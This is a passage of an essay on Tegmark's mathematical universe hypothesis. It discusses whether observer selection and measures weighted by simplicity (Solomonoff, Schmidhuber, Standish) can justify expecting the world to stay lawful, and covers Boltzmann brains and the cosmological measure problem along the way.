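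These conditions explain a good deal. If the strong nuclear force were 4 per cent stronger, the sun would immediately explode. If space had more than three dimensions, there would be no stable atoms. Observers who depend on suns and atoms should not be surprised that the force is not that strong and that space has no more than three dimensions.

Selection has even led to a successful prediction. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes how the physicist Steven Weinberg asked in 1987 how strongly empty space could push itself apart without preventing galaxies from forming. He found a limit about 10^118 times smaller than the value that seems natural in quantum gravity. In 1998, astronomers found that space does push itself apart, at a strength not far below Weinberg's limit. If the strength varies from one region of a multiverse to another, this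 is roughly what a typical inhabitant of a region with galaxies should see. But calling an inhabitant "typical" requires a measure, here one that treats all the small values as equally common.

Selection also explains why the past looks orderly. Thinking takes time, and a thinker's nerves and memory have to work in much the same way from one day to the next. So anyone who can ask why the world has been lawful must have a past lawful enough to produce them.

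### Lawless continuations

A person can meet Tegmark's conditions until noon in a world that becomes lawless at noon, even though the predictability condition seems to rule out events such as a teacup turning into a pheasant. For example, structure A might follow the known laws throughout, while structure B matches A exactly until noon and is lawless afterwards. At a minute to noon, the person in B has the same body, memories and thoughts as the person in A, and both have been making successful predictions for decades.

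Let e be the fact that someone exists with exactly your experience up to a minute before noon. Bayes' theorem gives

P(B | e) / P(A | e) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(e | B) / P(e | A)]

Both structures contain such a person, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Your existence is therefore no evidence about which structure you are in. The self-indication assumption does not change this, because each structure contains the same number of people with your evidence. If only one of the two structures were real, the self-sampling assumption could even make B more probable. If the breakdown at noon killed everyone, B would have fewer observers in total, and the Doomsday argument would apply. If both structures are real, the odds depend only on their weights.

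One could tighten the definition of an observer to require that its predictions keep succeeding. Then nobody in B would be an observer. But at a minute to noon, people could not tell whether they were observers, and they would have just as much reason as before to worry about the teacup.

A stable past isn't much evidence of a stable future either. Suppose that in each second the world either keeps its laws or breaks one, and that every possible sequence of ten seconds occurs in exactly one structure. Of the 1,024 sequences, two begin with nine lawful seconds, and one of those two breaks a law in the tenth. If all the structures have equal weight, someone who has seen nine lawful seconds should give the tenth an even chance of being lawful. After nine hundred lawful seconds, the chance for the next would still be even. Selection can explain why everyone who reaches the tenth second remembers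 nine lawful ones, since a breakdown may leave no survivors, but it doesn't make the tenth more likely to be lawful. And because there are many more ways to break a law than to keep it, the chance should be lower than even.

Damgaard (2024), in *Existence, consciousness, and ethics*, argues that this kind of equal treatment refutes Tegmark's hypothesis. If brains carrying out exactly the same computation share a single experience, then every possible experience happens exactly once in a large enough multiverse. Damgaard concludes that you are as likely to see a dropped ball pass through a table as to see it bounce. The weak step is going from "each happens once" to "each is equally likely", which requires a choice of weights. Another of his arguments, from quantum mechanics, also relies on an even distribution. He admits that he has no axiom to supply one, but replies that the hypothesis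 doesn't rule one out. However, an endless list of structures can't have an even distribution, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, never to one.

### Why counting does not help

A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* gives another reason why equal weights over an endless list are impossible. Suppose you draw two positive whole numbers at random, with every number equally likely. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are no larger and infinitely many are larger, so once you see it, you will be certain that the second is larger. You know this before you look, so you should already be certain of it. But if you looked at the second number first, you would be just as certain that the first was larger.

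Tegmark's proposed prediction rule depends on an even draw of this kind, because he derived it from a uniform prior over locations.

Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, compares reasoning about infinitely many observers to fishing. If some lakes contain mostly large fish and others mostly small ones, catching a large fish is evidence about which lake you are on. But if every lake contains infinitely many of each, you cannot find the chance of catching a large one by dividing the number of large fish by the total. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people on planets have exactly your experience, and so do infinitely many brains that formed by chance.

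Mathematicians can compare infinite sets by cardinality. Two sets have the same cardinality if one can pair off their members with none left over. The primes have the same cardinality as the whole numbers, because one can pair 1 with the first prime, 2 with the second, and so on. An argument between bloggers in 2025 centred on cardinality.

### Galaxies of the deceived

Scott Alexander began the argument with a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. Some theists argue that only a designer could have given the constants of nature values that suit life. Alexander answered that if all mathematical objects exist, conscious beings will inevitably find themselves in one that can support them. Since nobody can give every member of an infinite set an equal chance of being picked, he proposed giving simpler objects more weight.

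The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that Tegmark's view destroys induction. He reasoned that infinitely many worlds match ours until one second from now and then turn into jelly or a pile of beans, and infinitely many do not, so nobody has reason to think they live in a world that carries on. He used a thought experiment to answer the objection that worlds that change like this are rarer.

Imagine an endless row of galaxies, numbered from 1. Each contains 10 billion people who are right about their world and one who is deceived, so the deceived seem rare. Now move the deceived people from the first 100 trillion galaxies into galaxy 1, those from the next 100 trillion into galaxy 2, and so on. The people and their beliefs are the same as before, but every galaxy now contains 100 trillion deceived people and 10 billion who are right, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Bentham's Bulldog argued that if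 moving people can change how rare the deceived are, their rarity cannot show that there are fewer of them. By cardinality, there are equally many of each. Alexander summarises the conclusion as that you should always seriously suspect you are one of the deceived.

Readers commenting at Astral Codex Ten objected that cardinality is only one way to measure size, and usually a crude one. A rectangle of area 2 contains as many points as a rectangle of area 1, but is twice as large. Multiples of a billion can be paired off with the other whole numbers, but as one counts upwards, their share approaches one in a billion. Cardinality also doesn't give consistent probabilities. If equal cardinality meant equal probability, dividing people into the deceived and the undeceived would give you a 1 in 2 chance of being deceived. Splitting the undeceived into left-handers and right-handers would make three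 groups of equal cardinality, so your chance would become 1 in 3.

Several commenters preferred to take a limit. The share of deceived people is one in 10,000,000,001 however many galaxies one counts in the original row, so they considered that the natural figure for the whole row. Another commenter asked what the limit should run over, since worlds are not laid out in space and a different arrangement would give a different result.

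That reply is weak in the case of the galaxies, because people live in particular places, and if nobody has moved them, the original grouping is the real one. It is stronger at Level IV, because different mathematical structures have no positions relative to one another, so nobody can say whether the structures with jelly in them are really spread thinly among the others or bunched together.

Alexander's own reply used an example about superlatives. Suppose each world has 10 billion people, and take ten titles such as the richest, tallest or ugliest person in your world. With infinitely many worlds, there are as many richest people as ordinary ones by cardinality, so by Bentham's Bulldog's reasoning you should have an even chance of holding each title. Holding none of the ten would then be as unlikely as ten fair coins all landing tails, about 1 in 1,000, yet you almost certainly hold none.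 Alexander concluded that anyone who believes in infinitely many people, including Bentham's Bulldog, needs a measure that gives worlds unequal weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so Tegmark's extra weight for simple worlds is not an "epicycle", an assumption added only to rescue his theory.

The superlatives are a good reason to reject cardinality as a guide to what to expect, but not a reason to favour lawful worlds. If we list the worlds in any order, give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and share each world's weight equally among its people, your chance of being the richest person in your world is one in 10 billion, as it should be. This holds even if all the worlds at the top of the list are about to turn into jelly. Everyone who believes in infinitely many worlds needs some measure, but Tegmark needs one that favours lawful worlds, which is a further assumption.

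Assuming only that the structures have some probability distribution does not ensure that lawful ones dominate. One commenter thought this very weak assumption was enough, because any probability distribution over the whole numbers puts nearly all its weight on some finite stretch at the beginning, so if the structures are numbered from simple to complex, the simpler ones must dominate. But that stretch can be arbitrarily long, and it may contain far more lawless structures than lawful ones.

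### Boltzmann brains

The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga raised a different objection to Alexander. Universes whose constants do not allow life to evolve may still contain observers, because random motion will very occasionally arrange particles into a working brain. If universes suited to life are rare enough, most observers are brains formed this way, and most of those brains have jumbled experiences. Ordered experience like ours therefore counts against the view that all universes exist. Climenhaga doubted that any principled weighting would avoid this problem.

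The idea goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our part of the universe might be a chance fluctuation in a much larger universe that was otherwise dead. The probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the amount by which it lowers entropy, a measure of disorder:

P(ΔS) ∝ e^(−ΔS)

Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. In 1931 Arthur Eddington pointed out that a universe that arose as a fluctuation should be as disorganised as the existence of mathematical physicists allows. Richard Feynman added that if our surroundings were a fluctuation, we should expect to find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new. Selection predicts only as much order as observers need, but telescopes keep finding more galaxies, which are far more order than that.

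Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how common such brains would be. The accelerating expansion of space gives even empty space a tiny temperature. If a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, forming one in space that cold lowers the entropy by about 10^66, so brains form at a rate of roughly e^(−10^66). This number is so small that it makes no difference whether the rate is per second or per billion years. Carroll then imagines two universes with the same ordinary inhabitants, between 10^11 and 10^124 of them. One lasts about as long as ours has so far and produces essentially no Boltzmann brains. The other lasts about e^(10^122) seconds and produces about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains, which far outnumber the ordinary inhabitants. Whether Boltzmann brains dominate depends on whether they can form at all and how long the universe lasts.

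Alexander replied to Climenhaga with a rough estimate. He took from Wikipedia an unsourced figure of one Boltzmann brain every 10^500 years in our universe, which gives an expected 10^−490 brains in the roughly 10^10 years since the big bang. He assumed that an inhabited universe has about 10^10 ordinary observers, so it would take 10^500 universes of this age to produce as many Boltzmann brains as one inhabited universe has ordinary observers. He also used an estimate that about one universe in 10^229 has constants that suit life. On these figures, ordinary observers would outnumber Boltzmann brains by about 10^271 to 1. Alexander called both main figures "extremely made up" and claimed only that critics would have to do such a calculation convincingly for their objection to stand.

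Carroll's much lower rate of formation would strengthen Alexander's case. A bigger problem is that Alexander counts only the period in which universes still have matter and stars, and sets aside the endless later period as one of many paradoxes of infinity. By his own figures, Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers if universes last longer than about 10^281 years. His estimate also applies a figure for our universe to universes with other constants, and gives every universe the same weight. It does not help with the teacup either, because the people in a lawless continuation are ordinary, evolved observers until the laws fail.

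### Why believing you are a Boltzmann brain undermines itself

A common argument against theories with too many Boltzmann brains is that if such a theory were true, you would probably be one, and you are not. Carroll thinks this argument is too quick to assume that you are not one. You can see that you have arms and an office, but some fluctuations include arms and an office. You can look again and find that the sky is still there, but in a universe that fluctuates for long enough, most observers with exactly your evidence, including the apparent memory of looking again, are fluctuations too.

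Carroll's own objection is that these theories are cognitively unstable. If physics convinces you that you are probably a fluctuation, then your memories of learning physics probably formed by chance, and so did the calculations that convinced you. You no longer have any reason to trust them. The theory might be true, but nobody could believe it with good reason. Carroll recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero or close to it, partly on pragmatic grounds.

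Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but says that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. If most Boltzmann brains have jumbled experiences, then ordered experience is improbable under a theory in which they outnumber other observers. This argument works only if one compares oneself with the jumbled brains as well. Carroll prefers to compare himself only with observers who share his data, so the disagreement is partly another case of the reference class problem.

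Carroll's argument applies to some mathematical structures, such as one that begins five minutes ago with everyone's false memories already in place. It is harder to apply to lawless futures. The person in structure B has accurate memories, and the physics they learned is correct about everything up to noon. Expecting a pheasant gives them no reason to doubt those memories. It also doesn't undermine Tegmark's case for the hypothesis, which starts from a premise about external reality and does not rely on the future resembling the past. Someone could consistently accept the hypothesis and expect chaos in the next second. Even where Carroll's argument applies, it gives a reason to reject a theory on which most observers like us are deceived, but it doesn't show that Tegmark's theory avoids that result.

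### The same problem in cosmology

Physicists face a smaller version of this problem even within a single set of fundamental laws. In many models of cosmic inflation, the expansion never stops everywhere at once. Bubbles like our own universe keep forming, and the space between them keeps growing, making room for more. Everything that can happen in a bubble then happens infinitely many times. The measure problem is the question of how to assign probabilities in such a universe.

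The usual approach is to count the finite number of observers within a cutoff, then move the cutoff further and further away. But the answer can depend on the kind of cutoff. Suppose that ten times as many bubbles form in each billion years as in the billion before, and that each bubble produces one civilisation early on and another a billion years later. If you count all the civilisations that have appeared by a given time, you find about ten early ones for every late one, because most bubbles are still too young to have produced the late one. Counting at a later time does not change the ratio. If you instead count over each bubble's whole history, the ratio is one to one.

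Real models of inflation can produce new space so fast that an early civilisation seems overwhelmingly more likely than a late one. *The Observer Class Hypothesis* (Garrett, 2011) describes this youngness paradox, in which we should expect to belong to the earliest civilisation possible after the big bang. Under other assumptions, the typical observer is a Boltzmann brain. Some proposed measures count events along a single path through space-time, and others count them across whole volumes. Garrett says that physicists hope the right choice of measure will make ordinary experiences like ours typical. Choosing a measure for that reason alone would be circular, as it would be at Level IV.

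The measure problem remains open in 2026. Janssen calls it unsolved, and *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a natural measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists it among the problems that weaken inflation's predictive power. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) holds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, though the problem is milder in its own model, where every region ends up in the same kind of vacuum. The choice of measure can matter enormously. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) recounts how physicists who favoured inflation found a measure that made it almost certain, while sceptics found one that gave it a probability of 1 in 10^85.

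Some physicists try to avoid the infinities. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) traces them to confusing quantum uncertainty with real random fluctuations, but says the problem may return in theories where quantum states collapse at random. Carroll and two colleagues have similarly argued that nothing happens in the quantum state that empty space eventually settles into, so no brains form there. This depends on disputed questions about how to interpret quantum mechanics.

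Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, keeps the endless future but describes it differently. In the usual description, space expands and particle masses stay constant. In the alternative, space stays the same size and particles grow heavier. No measurement could tell the two apart. Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers in the usual description. In the alternative, later brains would be heavier and so form exponentially less often, and Shimon finds that ordinary observers outnumber them. He takes this as a reason to prefer the alternative. But the number of brains that form should not depend on how one describes them, so if the descriptions are equivalent, at least one of the counts must be wrong.

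McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a more radical solution, which treats the observer's own state as fundamental and the world as secondary. Most cosmologists still treat the world as fundamental and continue to look for a measure. They can work with a space-time, whose clocks and volumes suggest places to put a cutoff. But the structures at Level IV share no time or space, so any weights must come from something else about them, such as the length of the description each one needs.

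## Weighting structures by simplicity

Every structure that a finite text can describe has a shortest description, and a measure can weight structures by the length of that description. If the weight halves with each extra bit, the weights of an infinite list of structures can still add up to a finite total. Lawful worlds then get far more weight than lawless ones, because one short law can replace an enormous amount of detail.

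### Programs as descriptions

The length of a description depends on its language. Computer scientists use programs as descriptions, written in 0s and 1s for one chosen universal computer. A universal computer is a machine that can imitate any other computer, given the right program. A laptop would be universal if its memory could grow without limit. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes the chosen computer print x (coded as a string of bits) and stop.

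The first billion digits of pi have a short description, because a short program can calculate them. Most strings have no such description. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. No general method calculates K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. But as *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains, one can run all programs in parallel and keep track of the shortest found so far that prints x, which gives an upper limit on K(x) that improves over time.

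Algorithmic probability uses the same machine but chooses its input by tossing a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). No program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each one ends. For example, 0, 10 and 11 could all be programs, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but then 1 could not be a program as well. This rule keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the machine prints x:

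P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that prints x

The shortest program that produces an object x contributes the most to its weight, P(x). If K(x) is the length of that program in bits, P(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. An object whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's therefore has roughly a thousandth of the weight.

### Schmidhuber's Great Programmer

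Ray Solomonoff developed algorithmic probability in the 1960s as a theory of prediction. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to whole universes. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagines a Great Programmer who runs every possible program. Each program outputs the history of a universe as a series of bit strings, one for its state at each moment. The first program gets every second step of the computer's time, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed.

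The instructions for computing every universe are very short, whereas those for computing a single universe, with its own particular noise, are usually very long. It therefore takes less information to specify all universes than to specify ours alone.

However, the inhabitants cannot work out what to expect just from knowing that every program runs. Many programs begin by printing our history so far, and most of them are very long. Schmidhuber calls algorithmic probability the obvious candidate for weighting them. It gives most of the weight to short programs, and because a short program cannot specify a great deal of irregularity later on, he writes that "we may hope that our universe will remain regular."

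Our history is not perfectly regular, because quantum events seem to happen at random, and a program for our history has to include a record of their outcomes. The laws of physics shorten that record by giving each outcome a probability, so the program can use short codes for likely outcomes and long codes for rare ones.

Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a longer paper, combines the weights with observer selection. If P(x) is the prior weight of universe x, then for every universe that contains you,

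P(you are in x) ∝ P(x)

Selection rules out universes that don't contain you, and the prior sets the relative probabilities of the rest. Selection alone could not distinguish a lawful world from one whose laws fail at noon, because both contain you, but the prior can. The formula does not include the number of copies of you in each universe.

The same paper proposes a second prior, the speed prior, which penalises programs for long running times as well as for length and can lead to very different expectations. Under this prior, everything that the fastest method of computing all universes has not computed by time t has a total weight proportional to 1/t. Schmidhuber predicts from this that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, should follow a hidden pattern produced by a short, fast program. He also predicts that, unless the early universe was unusually hard to compute,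 the chance that ours will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n). He acknowledges that both predictions depart from mainstream physics.

### Standish's reading observers

In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish tries to derive the same preference for simplicity without a Great Programmer. (Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.) He supposes that every infinite string of 0s and 1s exists as the description of a world, and that all are equally likely. The items on an endless list can't all be given equal weights, but infinite strings can be treated equally by letting a fair coin decide each bit. Each complete string then has zero probability, but the strings that begin with 0110 have a combined probability of 1/16.

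An observer has to make sense of a string in a finite time, so it can read only the beginning. If the first n bits settle what the string means to that observer, then all strings that share those bits describe the same world to it, and they make up 2^(−n) of the total. Simpler worlds are fixed by fewer bits, so a larger share of strings describes them. Using the self-sampling assumption, Standish concludes that we should expect to live in one of the simplest worlds that can contain observers.

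But observers go on reading for as long as they live. If an observer reads each new bit literally, the next is as likely to be 0 as 1 whatever came before, so a lawful past doesn't make a lawful future more likely. The world is stable only if the observer treats the string as a program, whose early bits determine much of what happens later, or can ignore most of the later bits. Standish argues for the second option. Evolution has made us good at seeing patterns through noise, since our ancestors had to distinguish a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly. A world with small random disturbances therefore looks to us like a similar world without them. This may well be true of small disturbances, but anyone would notice a large one, such as a teacup turning into a bird.

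### The price of breaking a law

Standish's argument about an event that large is based on how much information it requires. If a fire-breathing dragon formed out of the air, a description of the world would have to specify the states of some 10^30 molecules. Describing the big bang and the laws of physics takes very little information by comparison.

Suppose one program generates a lawful world, and a second copies it but does something different at step n. Suppose also that the history runs for 10^60 steps. (Our universe is nearly 10^61 Planck times old, and the Planck time is the shortest interval that physicists normally consider.) Specifying an arbitrary step out of 10^60 takes log₂(10^60) bits, or about 200. The second program is therefore at least 200 bits longer than the first, and its weight is about 10^(−60) times the first's.

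This factor remains even when one counts all the things that could happen at step n. The cup could turn into a pheasant, a dragon or any of an astronomical number of shapeless messes, and the observer's risk is the total for all of them, but each one needs its own description. If m bits are enough to describe what happens, there are at most 2^m possibilities, each with a further penalty of 2^(−m), so together they contribute a factor of at most 1. One can see this more directly by imagining a program that follows the laws until step n and then copies its remaining input, the coin tosses, straight to its output. This program covers every possible mess, but it still has to name the step. Standish's 10^30 molecules therefore make a particular dragon extremely unlikely, but the protection against chaos in general comes from the 200 bits needed to name the step.

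An exception of this kind is still very unlikely. A second contains about 10^43 Planck times, so the chance of one occurring in the next second is roughly 10^(−17).

A failure at a particular step incurs a much smaller penalty if the step is easy to name. For example, a program can express step 10^60 in a few dozen bits as "a one followed by sixty zeros". Such steps are rare, because fewer than about a million numbers have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Noon tomorrow is hard to name this way, though it sounds simple to us, because a program that starts from the big bang would have to pick out the earth, its rotation and a particular day.

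*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) proves a general version of this result. Let L be the length of the shortest program for the lawful history. If the law has held until step n, then

P(the law breaks at step n) ≤ C · 2^(2L − K(n))

where C is a constant that does not depend on n. The proof uses the fact that a history can break the law for the first time at only one step. If one adds up the weights of all the ways of breaking it at step 1, step 2 and so on, the total therefore cannot exceed 1. Few steps can have a large share of that total, and a program that knows the law can pick those few out briefly. Any step that needs a long description must have a small share.

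The term 2L makes this bound weaker than the simple calculation. If the laws take 1,000 bits, the bound rules out nothing at a step that takes only 200 bits to name. This gap is more than a defect of the proof, because another law at least as short as ours might agree with everything observed so far and then differ tomorrow, much as Einstein's theory of gravity agrees with Newton's until one looks closely at Mercury's orbit. The factor of 10^(−60) applies to exceptions added to a known law, not to a rival law that is just as short.

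### What Solomonoff's bound guarantees

Solomonoff proved a limit on how often rival laws can mislead someone who predicts by algorithmic probability. Suppose a world produces its history one bit at a time, and a program of K(μ) bits can compute the true probability of each bit from the ones before. Let qₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, and pₜ the predictor's estimate. Then, on average,

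Σ (pₜ − qₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ)

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared error. This total covers an endless history, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

If the true law is deterministic and takes 1,000 bits, its program starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000). After each bit, the predictor discards all the programs that got it wrong. Whenever the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, discarding them removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the true program's share at least doubles. The share cannot exceed 1, so such a doubling can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the world lasts.

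The theorem limits the number of surprises, but not when they occur. It also holds in worlds whose laws break down, provided a program can compute them. The program for a world that breaks down at noon is about 200 bits longer than the program for ours, so the bound is about 200 surprises higher, and these may include the breakdown itself. The theorem therefore guarantees that a predictor will eventually do well in any computable world, but we cannot use it to determine which one we are in. To conclude that we are probably in the stable one, we also have to assume that the weights are the right probabilities for our being in each world.

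### Which computer?

All these weights depend on the choice of universal computer. The standard reply is that the choice makes only a limited difference, because a universal machine can run a translator for programs written for any other machine. *Law without law* (2017) explains that descriptions on the first machine are therefore longer by at most the length of the translator, which is the same whatever one describes. Schmidhuber takes this to show that the choice of machine is not important.

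The choice of universal computer doesn't matter in many mathematical theorems, because the strings grow longer while the program that translates between computers stays the same length. But an observer who wonders about tomorrow is comparing two particular continuations, and a constant can decide which of them has more weight. A universal computer could have a built-in instruction, one bit long, that prints our history up to noon tomorrow and then a pheasant. If translating between this computer and an ordinary one takes 1,000 bits, the weights they assign can differ by a factor of up to 2^1,000, or about 10^301, which is more than enough to cancel the penalty of 10^(−60).

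*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the dependence of description length on the choice of programming language as a major criticism of the measure. Tegmark has the same concern about weighting structures by length and knows of no obvious candidate for the right way to code them. Aaronson asks what fraction of the mathematical multiverse consists of worlds that contain only a single cube. Answering this would require choosing a programming language and deciding whether a cube needs faces or only corners and edges, how to read a string of bits as a cube, and whether two programs that print the same cube describe one universe or two.

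Whether the pheasant machine is contrived depends on the language used to judge it. Ordinary programming languages need a long program to imitate it, but it may also need a long program to imitate them. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a neutral way to decide which machines are natural. He let universal computers imitate one another at random, expecting the process to seldom reach unnatural machines because they are hard to imitate. If the proportion of time spent at each machine had settled to a fixed value, that value would have given the machine a weight without anyone having to choose a preferred machine. He proved that no such proportions exist for the set of all computers, and gave a physical interpretation which suggests that every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller class of machines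 helps in part, but someone then has to choose the class.

Solomonoff's bound helps somewhat, because it limits the number of prediction mistakes on every universal machine, although a bad choice of machine leads to more of them. However, a machine that favors worlds where a pheasant appears from nowhere tomorrow makes no mistakes until tomorrow. In practice hardly anyone would choose that machine, because we already expect the world to stay lawful, but the weights were supposed to justify that expectation.

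In Standish's scheme, by contrast, the observer reads the strings, so the observer's own makeup fixes the language. This removes the free choice of language, but different kinds of observer will then assign different weights to the same worlds. It also does not explain why observers should be built to read strings in a way that makes lawful futures common.

### Structures that no program can describe

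Programs are finite strings, so one can list them all, but there are far more mathematical structures than programs. For example, a real number chosen at random has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so no finite program can print it. Weights based on programs therefore seem to leave out most mathematical structures.

Tegmark's restriction to computable structures would remove the excess. He arranges the possibilities in order:

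- No structures exist physically.
- Only finite structures do.
- Structures do if a program can work out any of their relations in a finite number of steps.
- Structures do even if some of their relations might take infinitely many steps. For instance, a program can search for two primes that differ by 2 and exceed a given number, but if there were none it would search for ever.
- Still more general structures do, including those with continuous space.

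Tegmark's computable universe hypothesis stops at the third possibility. In Schmidhuber's picture a computer generates history moment by moment, but in Tegmark's the program only has to define the relations between a structure's parts, past and future, and nobody has to run it.

Tegmark restricts his proposal to computable structures partly because of the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecidable. Tegmark suspects that a structure whose relations no program can compute is not properly defined and so does not exist. The restriction also avoids a paradox, because the collection of all computable structures is not itself computable and so does not have to contain itself. It also makes a measure possible, since every remaining structure has a finite description, and a description of n bits can have a weight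 of 2^(−n).

One difficulty is that successful physics relies on continuous quantities. Tegmark replies that, when he was writing, nobody had measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that some continuous theories, such as those of waves and diffusion in a medium, turned out to approximate the behaviour of atoms. He also considers replacing the real numbers with the algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. A program can compare and calculate with these exactly, but they do not support all the calculus that physicists need. Another difficulty is that there is no general method for determining whether two programs define the same structure, which matters if duplicates count twice.

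The restriction also seems to depart from the principle that all structures are equal. Tegmark guesses that the excluded structures are illusory and fundamentally undefined, so the restriction leaves out nothing real. Mathematicians who accept only what they can construct step by step will sympathise, but most others regard the real numbers as well defined.

Schmidhuber instead admits more histories. He considers machines that can go back and correct their output, and counts a history as describable if each of its bits eventually stops changing, even if nobody can tell when. This includes some histories that no ordinary program can print, but there are still only as many descriptions as there are finite programs. With random input, a short program that copies coin tosses forever can produce any infinite string. Each patternless string has zero probability, but together they have a probability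 greater than zero. Schmidhuber notes that, for one of his priors, this means there is a nonzero chance of ending up in a maximally complex universe.

Someone who believes that all mathematical structures exist, not only the computable ones, has to say that the uncomputable ones carry little or no weight. That may be consistent, but it means that countless real observers make little or no difference to what anyone should expect.

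### Are the weights an extra assumption?

Tegmark considers Level IV very economical because it does not single out some structures as real. He estimates that specifying all of it takes 0 bits, because it has no adjustable parameters. But a measure also distinguishes between structures. It can make one count a thousand times as much as another, although nothing inside either structure fixes that ratio. If labeling some structures as real is an unwanted addition to the theory, assigning weights to them would seem to be one too.

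A multiverse with weights has many more places where you could be than a single world with a label. The self-indication assumption therefore favours the multiverse, but this will not persuade people who reject that assumption.

Schmidhuber and Standish can reply that their preference for simplicity is not an added assumption. It follows from treating every sequence of coin tosses alike, because more sequences begin with a given short program than with a given long one. This is an advantage over assuming that simple worlds count for more, but one still has to choose what to treat alike. If the Great Programmer's schedule set the weights, the first program on the list would get half the total, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so a program's weight would depend on its place in the list.

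A more modest answer is that the weights tell us what to expect and add nothing to what exists. Scientists already prefer simple theories, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) finds this preference in all scientific inquiry. But scientists normally use it to choose between rival theories, of which at most one is true. At Level IV all the structures are real, and we are asking which one we are in. A preference for simple theories might lead someone to accept Level IV, but it doesn't follow that they should expect to live in a simple part of it.

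The hypothesis cannot predict anything without some such rule. In *Our Mathematical Universe*, a review of Tegmark's book of the same name, Woit objects that "put a measure" on the structures is an empty phrase until someone specifies the measure. He adds that counting structures equally would predict laws as complicated as possible, because complicated structures are more numerous, whereas the laws we know rest on remarkably simple mathematics. Aaronson complains that Tegmark can take elegant laws as a sign that the world is mathematical and ugly ones as a sign that observers find themselves in a random habitable structure. A definite weighting by simplicity answers both critics because it predicts the simplest laws that allow observers, and it would count heavily against the weighting if physics turned out to need a huge catalogue of arbitrary facts.

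Another proposal bases the weights on the process of doing mathematics. In *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, Wolpert and Kinney (2020) start from the observation that every physical reasoner sometimes makes mistakes, and ask what would follow if mathematics itself were random in the same way. They model a community of mathematicians as a machine whose steps are partly random. The machine keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. In each round it adds questions, tries to answer some of them, moves any answers to the list of claims, and occasionally removes an old claim. A question consists of a formal system (a set of symbols and rules) and a string of symbols. The possible answers are that the string is a theorem, the negation of a theorem, undecidable, or not a proper formula. Wolpert and Kinney assume that the probability of each body of claims approaches a limit as the machine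 runs forever.

Wolpert and Kinney say that earlier measures over mathematical universes cover only worlds in which every answer is correct. They suggest extending the measure to worlds with mistakes, and the version they find in some ways the most elegant uses one noisy machine to generate the probabilities of all the worlds. The weights would then come from the same source as the mathematics, but someone would still have to choose the machine, and now its level of noise too. Including worlds with mistakes may also threaten stability, because a rule that fails once at random is a lawless exception. How rare such failures are depends on the machine, since the definition doesn't limit them. Wolpert and Kinney describe their investigation as very preliminary.

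### Why not a simpler world?

A weighting that favours simplicity may favour it too much. Stoica (2015), in *And the math will set you free*, asks why we do not live in Rule 110 or the Game of Life. Both are cellular automata, worlds made of cells that are either on or off. In Rule 110 the cells form a single row, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries specifies all of that world's laws of physics. The Game of Life uses a flat grid and a rule nearly as short. Given a suitable starting pattern, each can carry out any computation that a computer can. If a mind is a kind of computation, either world could contain minds.

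Stoica raises the question against Tegmark's claim that we find ourselves in a world like this one because it suits observers. People who argue for that claim usually vary one constant of nature and keep the rest of physics fixed, so their arguments don't apply to worlds with entirely different laws. Weighting structures by simplicity makes the question harder. Tegmark estimates that specifying our laws and their constants takes about 1,000 bits, or perhaps 100 if a deeper theory explains the constants. Even if Rule 110 takes only 100 fewer bits to specify than our world, its weight is about 10^30 times greater.

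Part of the answer is that a full description of a cellular automaton includes its starting pattern as well as its rules, and a pattern that leads to thinking beings may take a great many bits to specify. A very simple pattern may never produce any. Schmidhuber gives the extreme case of a universe whose entire history is a row of commas, which is completely regular but far too simple for anyone to learn anything in it. Our own laws seem to produce observers from a simple beginning. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, which shows that suitable starting patterns exist, but nobody knows how often it produces observers from simple ones.

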